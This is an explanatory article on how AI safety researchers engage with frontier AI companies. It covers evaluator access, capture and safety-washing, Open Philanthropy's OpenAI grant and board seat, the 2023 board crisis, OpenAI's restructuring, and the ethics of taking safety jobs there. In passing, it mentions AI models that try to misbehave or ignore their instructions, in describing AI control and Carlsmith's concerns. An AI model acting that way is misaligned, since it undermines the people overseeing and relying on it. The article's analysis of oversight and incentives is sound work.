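# How AI safety researchers engage with AI companies, investors and industry, and what it costs them

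## The parties, the ways they work together, and the dispute

AI safety researchers try to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether people misuse a system or the system does things its developers never intended. They depend on the companies that build such systems. They need permission to study the newest models, many work for the companies, and some take the companies' money. The public also relies on these researchers to judge whether the companies behave safely. Since at least 2022, people in the field have argued in print over whether this closeness makes AI safer or mostly makes the companies look good.

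### Who the parties are

The AI safety community consists of the researchers, nonprofits, funders and advocates whose main aim is to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, wherever they work. Its nonprofits include METR and Apollo Research, which are third-party evaluators: organisations outside a company that test its models or review its safety claims. Much of the money comes from donors with ties to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that looks for the causes where a donation does the most good. The best-known of these donors is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025. Between January 2024 and December 2025 it gave more than $205 million to work on advanced AI, according to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*. (Transformer, a publication about AI, has Coefficient as its own main funder.)

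AI safety researchers deal with frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) count a general-purpose AI system as "frontier" if its performance is no more than a year behind the best in the world. The other parties are investors, business customers, sponsors of industry events, and vendors that sell safety and testing products.

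Investors and customers have their own reasons to want safety checks. If a credible outsider audited a model, buyers would not each have to test it, and Brundage and colleagues expect such audits to help developers win government contracts and obtain insurance. So commercial pressure does not always work against safety, although a buyer worried about faulty code may care little about catastrophic risks.

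Vendors of AI testing and auditing gain when safety rules become stricter. Three contributors to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, work for one such vendor, Irregular, which sells to AI companies and governments. The agenda recommends more testing and auditing, and its authors disclose that this could expand Irregular's market. This is a conflict of interest, a financial or personal stake that could bias someone's judgement, whether or not it does.

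The two sides also socialize to an unusual degree. The Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) compared this to a "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental activists go to the same parties.

### Why safety researchers came to depend on companies

University researchers developed many of the basic methods of modern AI, but the cost of using them at full scale outgrew university budgets. The research group Epoch AI's hand-picked list of notable AI models for 2025 includes 87 from industry and one from academia, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Developers withheld the training code for 80 of that year's 95 notable models, which makes it hard for outsiders to reproduce results or check safety claims.

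Computing power explains most of the gap. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers in which a typical respondent could use about four GPUs (the chips that train AI models) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. Training a frontier model in 2025 took more than 100,000 GPUs, according to Transformer. Public money has not closed the gap. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that when the US federal government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic research on AI, Google spent as much on DeepMind alone.

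Safety research also moved from universities to companies, partly because universities lacked chips. Until recently, most academics considered alignment, the work of making AI act in accordance with human values, a fringe subject. Federal agencies had little interest in funding it, and peer review was too slow for researchers who expected human-level AI within a few years. DeepMind and OpenAI offered money, prestige and, in the early years, considerable freedom. From about 2022, as both companies turned to selling products, they tightened control over what staff could publish. Nonprofits became the third option, more independent than companies and faster than universities.

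Safety researchers are in an awkward position because they depend on the companies they study. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that technology companies, unlike the subjects of most sciences, own the data about themselves and also pay for much of the research. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says that an outside evaluator of AI needs both access to the model and the developer's permission to test it.

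American law has so far done little to change that. In September 2026 executives of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed a White House document pledging to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) described the steps as voluntary. An Illinois law will require large frontier developers to undergo yearly outside audits from 2028. For now, an evaluator usually gets access because a company has invited or hired it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues observe in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) that the company controls the terms in both cases.

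### Forms of engagement, from loose to close

1. Speaking at industry events. A researcher gives a talk at a conference that AI companies sponsor. The tie can end when the talk does.

2. Advising. Safety experts comment on a company's plans or help to draft its rules. METR, for instance, worked on responsible scaling policies, which are a company's published rules linking stronger safeguards to stronger model capabilities.

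3. Testing. A third-party evaluator examines a model or a company's safety practices. The closest version is the embedded evaluator, whose staff work inside the company with continuing access to its systems and people. Some US states are also preparing for independent verification organisations, private assessors that a government licenses or registers to check AI companies against safety criteria. California passed a framework for them in September 2026, though it does not oblige any developer to use one.

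4. Selling services. The AI company becomes a customer, as it is for Irregular, and the seller has a reason to keep it happy.

5. Taking money. This covers fees, grants and donations. Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, and Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly. The two firms already ran a joint business group. Anthropic is also discussing trials with nonprofits that would use their own funds.

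6. Taking a job. The researcher gains colleagues, computing power and a view of unreleased models, and in return depends on the company for a salary. People also move the other way. Beth Barnes spent three years at OpenAI and left in 2022 to found the evaluator now called METR, partly because she expected to be more effective as a critic from outside, as TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* recounts.

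7. Founding a company. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic with safety as a stated aim. A founder of this kind needs investors and customers like any other, so the same people now carry both the safety goal and the commercial pressure.

One organisation can have several of these ties at once. The order is rough, since an evaluator with a desk inside a company may be closer to it than a start-up that sells it one product.

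### The case for engagement

Supporters of working with the companies make four claims.

- Engagement gives access. Nobody can examine an unreleased model from outside. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, and its announcement, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, offers them some of the internal resources its own researchers use, including source code, training data and saved copies of models from partway through training.

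- It influences decisions. Two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. The example comes from Brundage and colleagues, several of whom work for evaluators and so have a stake in the value of outside testing. It also involves governments, which a company may find harder to ignore than a nonprofit.

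- It brings resources. Safety researchers inside the companies have won significant computing power for alignment work, according to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*. Anthropic has estimated that about 6% of its research computing went to safety, a figure that rests on best-effort labels for a single week, as *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) notes. Even a small share of a frontier company's machines dwarfs an academic's four GPUs.

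- Good practice spreads. An evaluator that works with several companies can take a safeguard it saw at the most advanced one and recommend it to the others. This is an argument about what auditing could do more than a record of what it has done.

### The case against

The oldest worry is that helping AI companies speeds up the development of more capable AI, which leaves less time to make it safe. Safety experts who help a company also add to its talent and reputation, and some of their techniques improve its product. A model that follows human preferences more closely is safer in some respects, but it is also a better assistant and so easier to sell. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 safety experts in 2023 and early 2024, reports that the mistakes they commonly named included the community's support for the leading companies and the contribution this made to the AI race.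 The experts did not agree on this or any other mistake.

Capture happens when a person or body that should check an industry drifts towards that industry's interests, through money, access, careers or friendship. In March 2026, an adviser to ControlAI, a group that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI, accused AI evaluation organisations of this in *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*. According to the essay, insiders at these organisations said privately that they would lose access to models if they publicly criticised the companies. The insiders are anonymous, and the essay is not neutral, since it ends by recommending ControlAI as a better use of the reader's money. But evaluators do have an incentive to avoid criticising companies that control their access. One reader replied that staff also move between Wall Street and its regulators, because few other people understand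 finance, and that shared friends prove nothing about anyone's conduct. The same reader thought the point about access was much stronger, and that seems right.

The public may also discount an evaluator's findings, however careful the work, if people suspect that the evaluator answers to the company. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) treated OpenAI's November agreements with this suspicion, objecting that OpenAI could in many cases approve the members of the assessors' teams and choose which staff they spoke to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to read its tone with care, but an ordinary reader would still find those terms strange in an independent inspection.

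Finally, critics accuse the companies of safety-washing, and of using outside researchers to do it.

### What "safety-washing" means

Safety-washing is making a company or product look safer than it is. The word is based on "greenwashing", the practice of misleadingly presenting a business as good for the environment. Scholl (2022) proposed it in *Safetywashing*, published that July on LessWrong, a web forum where many alignment researchers post their work. Scholl's example of greenwashing was the oil company Chevron, which by this account spent little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and many millions on television advertisements about it. The AI example was a start-up that planned to train models to operate every kind of software and called this the "safest path to general intelligence". Scholl may not have been the first to use the word, since a commenter on the post recalled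 hearing it often in AI ethics circles in 2018.

In its older sense, "safety-washing" is about publicity. *Beware safety-washing*, which Lizka Vaintrob posted in January 2023, describes a company that sets up a safety team, shows it off to the press and gives it little power. People may then work for or fund a company they would otherwise have avoided. The company also has less reason to do the harder work of becoming safe, because it has already won approval with little effort.

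Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, used the word in a technical sense, to mean presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. For example, a company might train a larger model, find that it scores higher on a test described as a safety test, and announce that its AI has become safer. The announcement would be misleading if nearly any larger model would have scored higher, and Ren and colleagues found this to be true of many common safety tests.

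Neither sense requires a lie. Scholl allowed that some hotels that ask guests to reuse towels sincerely care about water, and that greenwashing often does the environment some good. The comparison with greenwashing is also imperfect, because anyone with the right instruments can measure a factory's emissions, while researchers still disagree about which work makes AI safe. An accusation of safety-washing may therefore mean only that the accuser prefers a different line of research.

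### Four questions to ask of any engagement

Both cases are plausible in general, and only particular episodes can show which claims hold and when. Four questions make the episodes comparable.

- What did the safety side seek? It might have wanted a vote on the board, a look at an unreleased model, a change in the rules, or simply an income.

- What did it give? Money and labour are easy to count. Silence, an endorsement or the loss of good staff to the company are harder to see and may cost more.

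- Who could walk away? A company that can end the arrangement cheaply has the upper hand over an evaluator that would lose its subject matter. METR's chief executive once told an interviewer that she would not describe its work up to then as "meaningful oversight", partly because confidentiality agreements left it with no formal authorisation to alert anyone to a danger.

- What changed? A fault that the company repaired or a release that it delayed counts for more than a meeting or a joint statement, provided the company would not have done the same thing anyway.

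## Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI and the board seat that came with it

In March 2017, when OpenAI was still a nonprofit research lab, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) announced $30 million of support for it over three years. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy was trying to buy influence over how a leading lab behaved, and the results have emerged over almost ten years.

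### What Open Philanthropy wanted

OpenAI had asked about money for safety research. Open Philanthropy instead proposed general support, which the lab could spend as it chose, and a partnership in which Karnofsky and one other director would oversee safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that the funder expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership rather than from what the money paid for.

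Open Philanthropy's argument for the grant started from a guess that, if AI capable of transforming society arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than any group that worked only on reducing risk. Open Philanthropy also doubted that anyone could plan ten years ahead, so it valued a close relationship with a leading lab, which would help it react to surprises, more than any single line of research. It hoped its involvement would make safety work more respectable and improve career prospects for people who wanted to do it. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and argue for alignment research and early analysis of policy problems.

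In its write-up of the grant, Open Philanthropy did not discuss whether the $30 million might speed up OpenAI's main work of advancing the state of the art in AI. That is a large omission for a funder worried about dangerous AI.

Open Philanthropy was franker about personal ties. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers, advised it on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy had relied heavily on its technical advisers in deciding that OpenAI and DeepMind were the labs most worth getting close to. It did not say which advisers, but at least two of its advisers worked at OpenAI. The disclosure let readers discount Open Philanthropy's judgement, but the conflict of interest remained, and Karnofsky lost his board seat because of it four years later.

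### What a director could and could not control

The directors of a nonprofit choose its chief executive, judge that person's work against the organisation's mission, and may dismiss someone who fails to advance it, but they do not manage the organisation themselves. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, explained this to a jury in 2026 as a paid expert for Elon Musk, the OpenAI co-founder who was suing the company, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Karnofsky therefore had a vote on who led OpenAI. By March 2019 he was one of eight directors, three of whom were OpenAI executives.

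That month OpenAI created a profit-seeking subsidiary, which the board would also govern, and moved most of its staff there. It needed billions of dollars for computing power, more than it expected to raise as a nonprofit. Under the design described in OpenAI (2019), investors and employees could earn a return up to a fixed cap, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The cap for the first investors was 100 times their money, so someone who put in $10 million could take out $1 billion before the nonprofit received any of the surplus.

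The legal protections looked strong. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors signed papers accepting that the mission came before their returns. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. Accounts differ on whether it could have had a board seat. OpenAI's Greg Brockman told Fortune (2019) that Microsoft was entitled to a seat on the nonprofit's board and had not used it, while Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* reports that it got no seat. Microsoft had little need for one, since by 2024 it had invested more than $13 billion and supplied much of the computing power OpenAI ran on.

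So the directors could dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, but they could not replace Microsoft's money or computers. They also could not make the staff stay, and the staff now had a financial interest in the subsidiary's success. The nonprofit's yearly expenses fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). The board also depended on Altman, whom it was supposed to supervise, for much of its information.

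### How the seat changed hands

Karnofsky resigned in autumn 2021. According to Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board*, his wife, Daniela Amodei, was helping to start Anthropic, a direct competitor, with her brother. Helen Toner, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, had joined the board that September. She was then at a Georgetown University think tank that Open Philanthropy had launched with a $55 million grant. Karnofsky had invited her to replace him, according to doc.surf's *Helen Toner*. But Karnofsky later described the funder's seat as lasting "a few years", and Toner seems to have served as an ordinary director with no formal duty to Open Philanthropy.

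Willison's *Before Altman's Ouster, OpenAI's Board Was Divided and Feuding* quotes a New York Times report that a senior scientist and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out before they left to found Anthropic. This first attempt to remove him failed. Directors then argued for more than a year over whom to appoint to empty seats, and by November 2023 only six were left: Altman, Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo.

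### The dismissal and its reversal

Sutskever had worried about Altman's leadership for about a year before he approached Toner. He confirmed in testimony that he wrote the board a memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Toner testified that no single event decided the matter. Her complaints were about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.

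In a podcast interview excerpted in *Helen Toner (ex-OpenAI board member)*, Toner said that the board learned from Twitter that OpenAI had released ChatGPT. She also said that Altman had not told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, while presenting himself as a board member with no financial interest in the company. McCauley told the court that the directors doubted they could trust what he told them. Altman denies being dishonest, and testified that he considers himself an honest businessperson. Even so, the board had little oversight of OpenAI if it learned about the company's most important product from social media.

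On 17 November 2023 Sutskever and the three outsiders used their legal power to dismiss Altman and remove Brockman from the board. Almost everyone the board depended on then turned against it. Investors pressed for Altman's return, Microsoft offered jobs to him and any colleagues who followed, and nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Sutskever himself signed the letter calling for Altman's reinstatement, and later said he did so to keep the company from being destroyed.

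Altman returned after five days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner and McCauley left the board. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI at the time, testified that the directors who replaced them lacked comparable safety experience.

California Insider's *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* quotes a podcast on which Altman said the board could legally fire him, but "in practice it didn’t quite work". He called this a governance failure of its own kind.

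### Was the grant a mistake?

Critics objected within weeks of the announcement. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, reasoned that $30 million was not a meaningful sum to OpenAI, so the lab must have wanted something else, most obviously Open Philanthropy's endorsement. By Hoffman's count, the grant was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. If this reading is right, the grant did much of its harm by leading safety-minded researchers to join OpenAI because a funder they trusted had vouched for it, and by leading others to keep their doubts to themselves.

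Hoffman probably underestimated how much the money mattered. Paid evenly at $10 million a year, the grant would have covered about a fifth of OpenAI's 2018 spending. That weakens the argument that only the endorsement mattered, but it adds to the worry about acceleration.

Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune financed Open Philanthropy, rejects that worry. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said there was essentially no chance that OpenAI would have failed to start without the grant. He thought it would most likely have run short of money sooner and created its for-profit arm earlier, and he even hoped that the grant had slowed things down. Another participant answered that with less money, OpenAI might have had to accept worse terms from investors or run fewer of the expensive experiments that eventually impressed Microsoft. Moskovitz had reread messages from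 the period and talked to Karnofsky, so he knew more than his critics did, but he was also defending his own grant, and the public evidence does not settle the question.

Moskovitz credited Karnofsky with "holding space" for safety and governance concerns during his four years on the board and with getting the leadership to spend time on them, but was unsure how much he could legally disclose. Karnofsky gave his own defence in an interview that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel released in January 2023 (Patel's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*). He accepted that faster AI progress is bad, other things being equal, but thought OpenAI had set some good precedents and cared more about the risks than whatever company would have taken its place. He also valued having had a part in its early decisions.

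Neither man named a decision that the board seat had changed. This seriously weakens the case for the grant, because Open Philanthropy had made "concrete differences" in OpenAI's activities one of its tests of success. Boards keep their discussions confidential for ordinary reasons, and such influence is hard to prove even with access to the minutes. Still, outsiders have to take the benefit on trust, although the endorsement was visible to them.

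Karnofsky's defence also came ten months before the board dismissed Altman. Karnofsky has disclosed in forum comments that his wife owns equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI, and he does not claim that this leaves his views unaffected.

Other people think the seat gave its holders real oversight of OpenAI and that they wasted it. Open Philanthropy gave it to a man who was about to marry into an OpenAI researcher's family. The board left vacancies unfilled until four members were enough to remove the chief executive, but those four had few allies when they did. They also explained their decision badly. One commenter on the forum thread *OpenAI announces new members to board of directors* complained that the board had told staff and partners nothing useful, and had not given even the interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, its reasons until he threatened to resign. The board might have kept more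 of the staff on its side if it had warned Microsoft beforehand and published examples to support its decision on the first day.

The board might have lost even with better preparation, because employees stood to lose money if the company fell apart and Microsoft could offer them jobs. On the most pessimistic reading, no director could have held out against investors once OpenAI needed billions from them. That reading fits the events of November 2023 well, but it fits what happened to OpenAI's structure over the next two years less well.

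### Who controls OpenAI since the 2025 restructuring

In September 2024, news broke that Altman planned to end the nonprofit board's control of OpenAI, as Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* recounts. According to Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control*, OpenAI had reportedly given investors in its last two funding rounds the right to reclaim $26.6 billion, plus interest, if the nonprofit did not give up control by certain deadlines.

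In May 2025 OpenAI dropped the part of its plan that would have ended the nonprofit's control, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states and could each have blocked the plan. Formal power withstood commercial pressure in this case, and it was held by officials whom OpenAI could not replace and whose staff it could not quickly hire away. This is evidence that oversight was not hopeless, but it is weaker evidence for the value of the board seat, because OpenAI was already a charity before Open Philanthropy gave it anything.

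OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025, removing the caps on investors' returns. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider its mission and the public as well as its shareholders. OpenAI's *Our structure* lists stakes of 26% for the Foundation, then worth about $130 billion, roughly 27% for Microsoft, and 47% for employees and other investors. The Foundation also has the right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

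The Foundation controls the company regardless of the size of its stake. It alone appoints the company's directors and can replace them at any time, and its safety committee can halt the release of a new model, according to *OpenAI completed restructuring, freeing it to go public*. But when the deal closed, seven of the Foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. The exception was Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee and attends company board meetings without a vote. OpenAI promised to give a second director the same status within a year. Until more directors give up their seats on the company's board, most of the people meant to check the company will also be its directors.

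Another difficulty is that the Foundation's directors could reduce the charity's own assets by billions of dollars if they stopped an important release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that the Foundation's interests in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, and that it gave away about $41 million that year. It has since promised at least $1 billion in grants within a year.

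Musk's side tried to use his lawsuit to test whether all this served the original mission. Schizer testified that the nonprofit had given up significant value in Microsoft's $10 billion investment of 2023, and again in the 2025 restructuring, without properly assessing what it got in return. He was answering hypothetical questions based on the facts as Musk's lawyer presented them. OpenAI's lawyer replied that the nonprofit's stake was now worth some $200 billion, and asked what part of its mission it could not afford. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that, after a jury had deliberated for two hours, the court dismissed Musk's claims on 18 May 2026 because he had filed them too late. The testimony about 2023 is useful evidence, given under oath, but no court has ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its charitable purpose.

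Later in 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, one of the two advisers who had shared a house with Karnofsky in 2017, to its board and its safety committee. He joined from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and his seat did not come with a grant. He has a vote at the Foundation, which can replace the company's directors, but he is only an observer on the company's board.

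## Taking a safety job at a frontier AI company

Many people who worry about AI could get a job at OpenAI or one of its competitors. A common source of advice on whether to take one is 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that helps people choose careers that do good. Its advice on these jobs has grown more cautious since 2023. It discloses a conflict of interest: its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president.

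### How the advice changed

In June 2023, 80,000 Hours published a review of working at a leading AI lab, which concluded "it's complicated". It thought OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic seemed "reasonably inclined towards safety", and listed the chance to shape a company's rules among the main attractions. It advised readers against marketing, fundraising and work that makes large models cheaper to train, unless they felt very good about the company. It thought many other jobs that advance AI capabilities, especially junior ones, seemed harmless or even useful.

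The review drew partly on a survey in which 80,000 Hours asked 22 people whether someone who wants to prevent an AI catastrophe should take jobs that also make AI more capable. Eleven replied, and 80,000 Hours published their answers as *Anonymous advice*. One thought that such work mainly hastens the destruction of everything. Another thought the line between safety and capabilities was too blurred to guide a career. A third listed considerations on both sides and advised readers not to be confident in any answer.

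Two of the experts separately warned that people's views can change gradually. One said that, in their experience, people at companies building advanced AI tend to believe, or come to believe, that alignment will be fairly easy, and blamed much of this on motivated reasoning and conformity. 80,000 Hours picked people it knew would disagree, so the survey shows the range of opinion well but is a poor guide to how common each opinion is.

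80,000 Hours substantially revised *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023) in August 2024. By then OpenAI's board had tried and failed to remove Sam Altman, and several senior safety researchers had quit. The verdict was still "it's complicated", but the article no longer listed the chance to shape the company among the main attractions. It now advised that wanting to influence the company's culture or decisions probably shouldn't be a big reason to join. It also added the drawback that financial and social incentives may make it harder to think objectively about risk.

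The revision sorts jobs more sharply than before.

- 80,000 Hours recommends research on alignment and on how models work internally, information security, some governance research, and work on rules for releasing models, such as responsible scaling policies.

- It advises against building more powerful models, and against jobs in business, product, marketing, communications, fundraising, HR, sales and operations, unless the applicant trusts the company's leadership a great deal.

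80,000 Hours rates security jobs highest because it guesses that protecting a powerful model from thieves does good no matter how irresponsible the model's owner is. It has also heard of companies nudging applicants for safety jobs towards other jobs during the application process. 80,000 Hours was still offering the 2024 text in September 2026, so the advice does not reflect what happened to OpenAI's safety staff that year.

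Critics have objected more to the organisation's job board, because a reader can click through to a vacancy without seeing the warnings. Ellen (2024) complained in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* that the board presented jobs such as prompt engineer and IT support at AI companies as "handpicked" to tackle the world's most pressing problems. Benjamin Hilton, who wrote the 2023 review, replied that even a non-safety job at one of these companies could be the best career step for some readers.

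Within months, 80,000 Hours had dropped that stance on OpenAI. By the summer of 2024 its job board listed only security and direct safety jobs there, and the board's manager said publicly that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety. By March 2026, 80,000 Hours said on the board that it did "not recommend almost any roles" at OpenAI. It kept listing some safety, policy and security jobs there because it thought OpenAI might build human-level AI within a decade, in which case that work could matter enormously.

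The sorting now affects more people. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why we’re increasing the AI focus of our job board* (2026), the board stopped listing mid-career and senior jobs in global health, animal welfare and climate change in response to that year's progress in AI. Experienced job seekers will now find little there except work related to AI and a few neighbouring risks.

### The case for going inside

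In *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety*, a researcher about to join a company's safety team expected the job to offer models, computing power, able colleagues and a shorter route to impact. An outsider with a new safety technique has to get the right employee to read about it, convince that person it is worth changing plans for, and hope the company then uses it. Inside the company, someone in the researcher's management chain is responsible for making that case. If human-level AI is only a few years away, outside work may arrive too late.

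The same researcher points out, though, that most promising approaches to AI safety began outside the companies, which adopted them later. The latest example was AI control, which the nonprofit Redwood Research pioneered. It is a set of methods for using a model safely even if the model is trying to misbehave.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given an unusually candid defence of taking a safety job at a frontier AI company. He spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it studying AI risk, and left in late 2025 to help Anthropic decide what character and values its model Claude should have. He puts the chance that AI destroys humanity's future in double digits. He also believes that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not let Anthropic try.

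He joined because he thought working there might be the best way he could help the arrival of advanced AI go well. He also thinks Anthropic does more good than harm, though he is less sure of this than he would like. A frontier company can study the most advanced models, show policymakers what those models do and support regulation with some authority. He considers Anthropic unusually likely to do these things, but he is wary of counting on it to do them when they would cost the company a lot of money. His decision did not depend on whether Anthropic does net good, because he thinks a particular job can be worth doing even at a company that does net harm.

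Carlsmith raised a serious objection to his own job, which was that careful instructions for Claude will not help much if the dangerous systems are the ones that ignore their instructions. He gave this some weight but thought the work was worth trying. He also settled in advance what he could say in public. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there, but he may write freely on other subjects if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. A less prominent applicant might struggle to get such terms.

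One reader replied that many Anthropic employees seem to share Carlsmith's fears but the company's lobbying does not appear to reflect them, and urged staff to press the policy team about it. If hundreds of worried employees cannot change what their company tells lawmakers, one more is unlikely to, although outsiders see only part of its lobbying.

### The case against

Ellen argues that even pure safety research at these companies does harm. He thinks safety researchers cannot keep up with other engineers, who make the models larger and connect them to more of the world. The techniques safety researchers do invent help the company sell its products. Managers can also reassign researchers to work they never agreed to do. Visible safety work also helps the company recruit idealistic engineers, lobby politicians and reassure customers.

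A commenter answered that slightly less capable people would do the safety-washing anyway. The commenter thinks a company will end up more careful if some employees keep insisting that the technology could kill everyone than if nobody does. The commenter would even take a job advancing capabilities, because colleagues can easily dismiss a member of the safety team but may listen to a worried engineer.

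Several software engineers have asked Joe Rogero whether to work at a frontier lab, and he always answers no. He credits the companies with some landmark research, but thinks most of their safety work "enables or excuses continued scaling" and doesn't address the hard problems. He is equally sceptical of people who plan to join and raise the alarm if things go wrong, because companies keep their most sensitive information for senior staff, an employee can usually blow the whistle only once, and the evidence has to convince non-experts. As for joining to gain experience, he thinks anyone a frontier company would hire as a researcher could already do good research elsewhere.

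One of Rogero's defenders illustrated the trade-off with a hypothetical example in which the companies have a 20% chance of solving alignment and the nonprofits, given enough time, have an 80% chance. A new employee raises the companies' chance by 0.01 percentage points but also speeds up AI, which leaves the nonprofits less time. In this example, the employee does net harm if the nonprofits' chance falls by more than 0.0025 percentage points.

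The limit is this low because the employee's contribution only matters if the nonprofits fail, which happens 20% of the time, while the nonprofits' loss matters whenever the companies fail, which is 80% of the time. (This treats the two efforts as independent. The limit is where 0.01 × 0.2 equals 0.0025 × 0.8.) A critic replied that the argument rests on a controversial premise, that the companies will fail at alignment while nonprofits can succeed. The premise does affect the result, since swapping the two starting chances raises the limit to 0.04 points, sixteen times higher. People who agree about everything a job involves can still disagree about whether to take it because they disagree about who is more likely to solve alignment, and nobody has good evidence for either starting chance.

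### Shares, salaries and colleagues

Frontier companies pay much of their staff's income in equity, meaning shares or the right to buy them. Employees usually receive it in stages, so someone who resigns early gives up part of it. 80,000 Hours reports that this leads some people to stay longer than they think they should. Until May 2024, OpenAI also used financial incentives to make departing staff promise not to criticise it.

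Equity also gives employees a reason to want their company to succeed commercially. A safety researcher who advises against releasing a model may be recommending something that would reduce their own savings. This bias is most worrying in people who decide whether to release models. It is harder to avoid at private companies, where staff can rarely sell their shares, than at Google and Meta, where employees could always sell theirs on the stock market.

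One of Carlsmith's readers asked why someone who would help shape and judge Claude had not made sure he had no financial stake in the answer. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the equity would go a long way toward removing it. He decided to accept the equity for the time being, partly to give money away and partly for his own security and his family, and said he might give it up later.

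An Anthropic employee said they hardly ever thought about the value of their shares when arguing for something that would cost the company money. Another reader replied that people do not notice everything that influences them. That is right, and it applies to honest people too. One decent argument for owning shares is that an employee who has them may persuade colleagues more easily, since they all stand to lose money together. Paying safety staff the same amount in cash would remove most of the problem without making safety jobs less attractive, but the company would have to agree.

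Colleagues may change a person's mind more than money does. 80,000 Hours advises people who join to keep friends outside the company, spend some working time with an outside research group if they can, and stay financially able to quit. In 2023 it suggested saving at least six to twelve months of living costs. These precautions are easy to take, but there is no evidence on how well they work.

### "Someone else would do it anyway"

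People often defend taking a job at an AI company by arguing that the company would otherwise hire someone else. This is called the replaceability argument. The following example illustrates it with invented numbers, where one point stands for a tiny, fixed change in the risk of catastrophe.

A company offers Anna a safety job. Her research would remove 10 points of risk, but it would also add 4 by making the company's models more useful and speeding up AI development. If she says no, the company will hire Ben, whose research would remove 7 points and also add 4. Anna's work would reduce risk by 6 points overall and Ben's by 3, so risk falls by 3 more points if she accepts.

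| Assumption | Anna's work | What happens if she declines | Effect of her accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of them adds 4 points of risk through acceleration | 10 − 4 = +6 | Ben: 7 − 4 = +3 | +3 |
| Each of them adds 12 | 10 − 12 = −2 | Ben: 7 − 12 = −5 | +3 |
| Anna would add 12, and the company would not hire Ben | −2 | Empty post: 0 | −2 |
| Anna would add 12, but Ben only 8 | −2 | Ben: 7 − 8 = −1 | −1 |

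The replaceability argument is strongest in the second row. The job does more harm than good whoever takes it, but Anna still improves matters by accepting, because Ben would speed up AI just as much and achieve less. To justify accepting with these numbers, Anna needs to believe that the company is more than 40% likely to hire Ben if she refuses. The argument fails in the third row because the post would stay empty if she refused. It also fails in the fourth row, even though the company is certain to hire Ben if she refuses, because the skill that makes Anna better at safety research also makes her better at speeding up AI.

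Anna's other options matter too. If she could remove 5 points of risk at a nonprofit, she should turn down even the job in the first row, because taking it would reduce risk by only 3 points.

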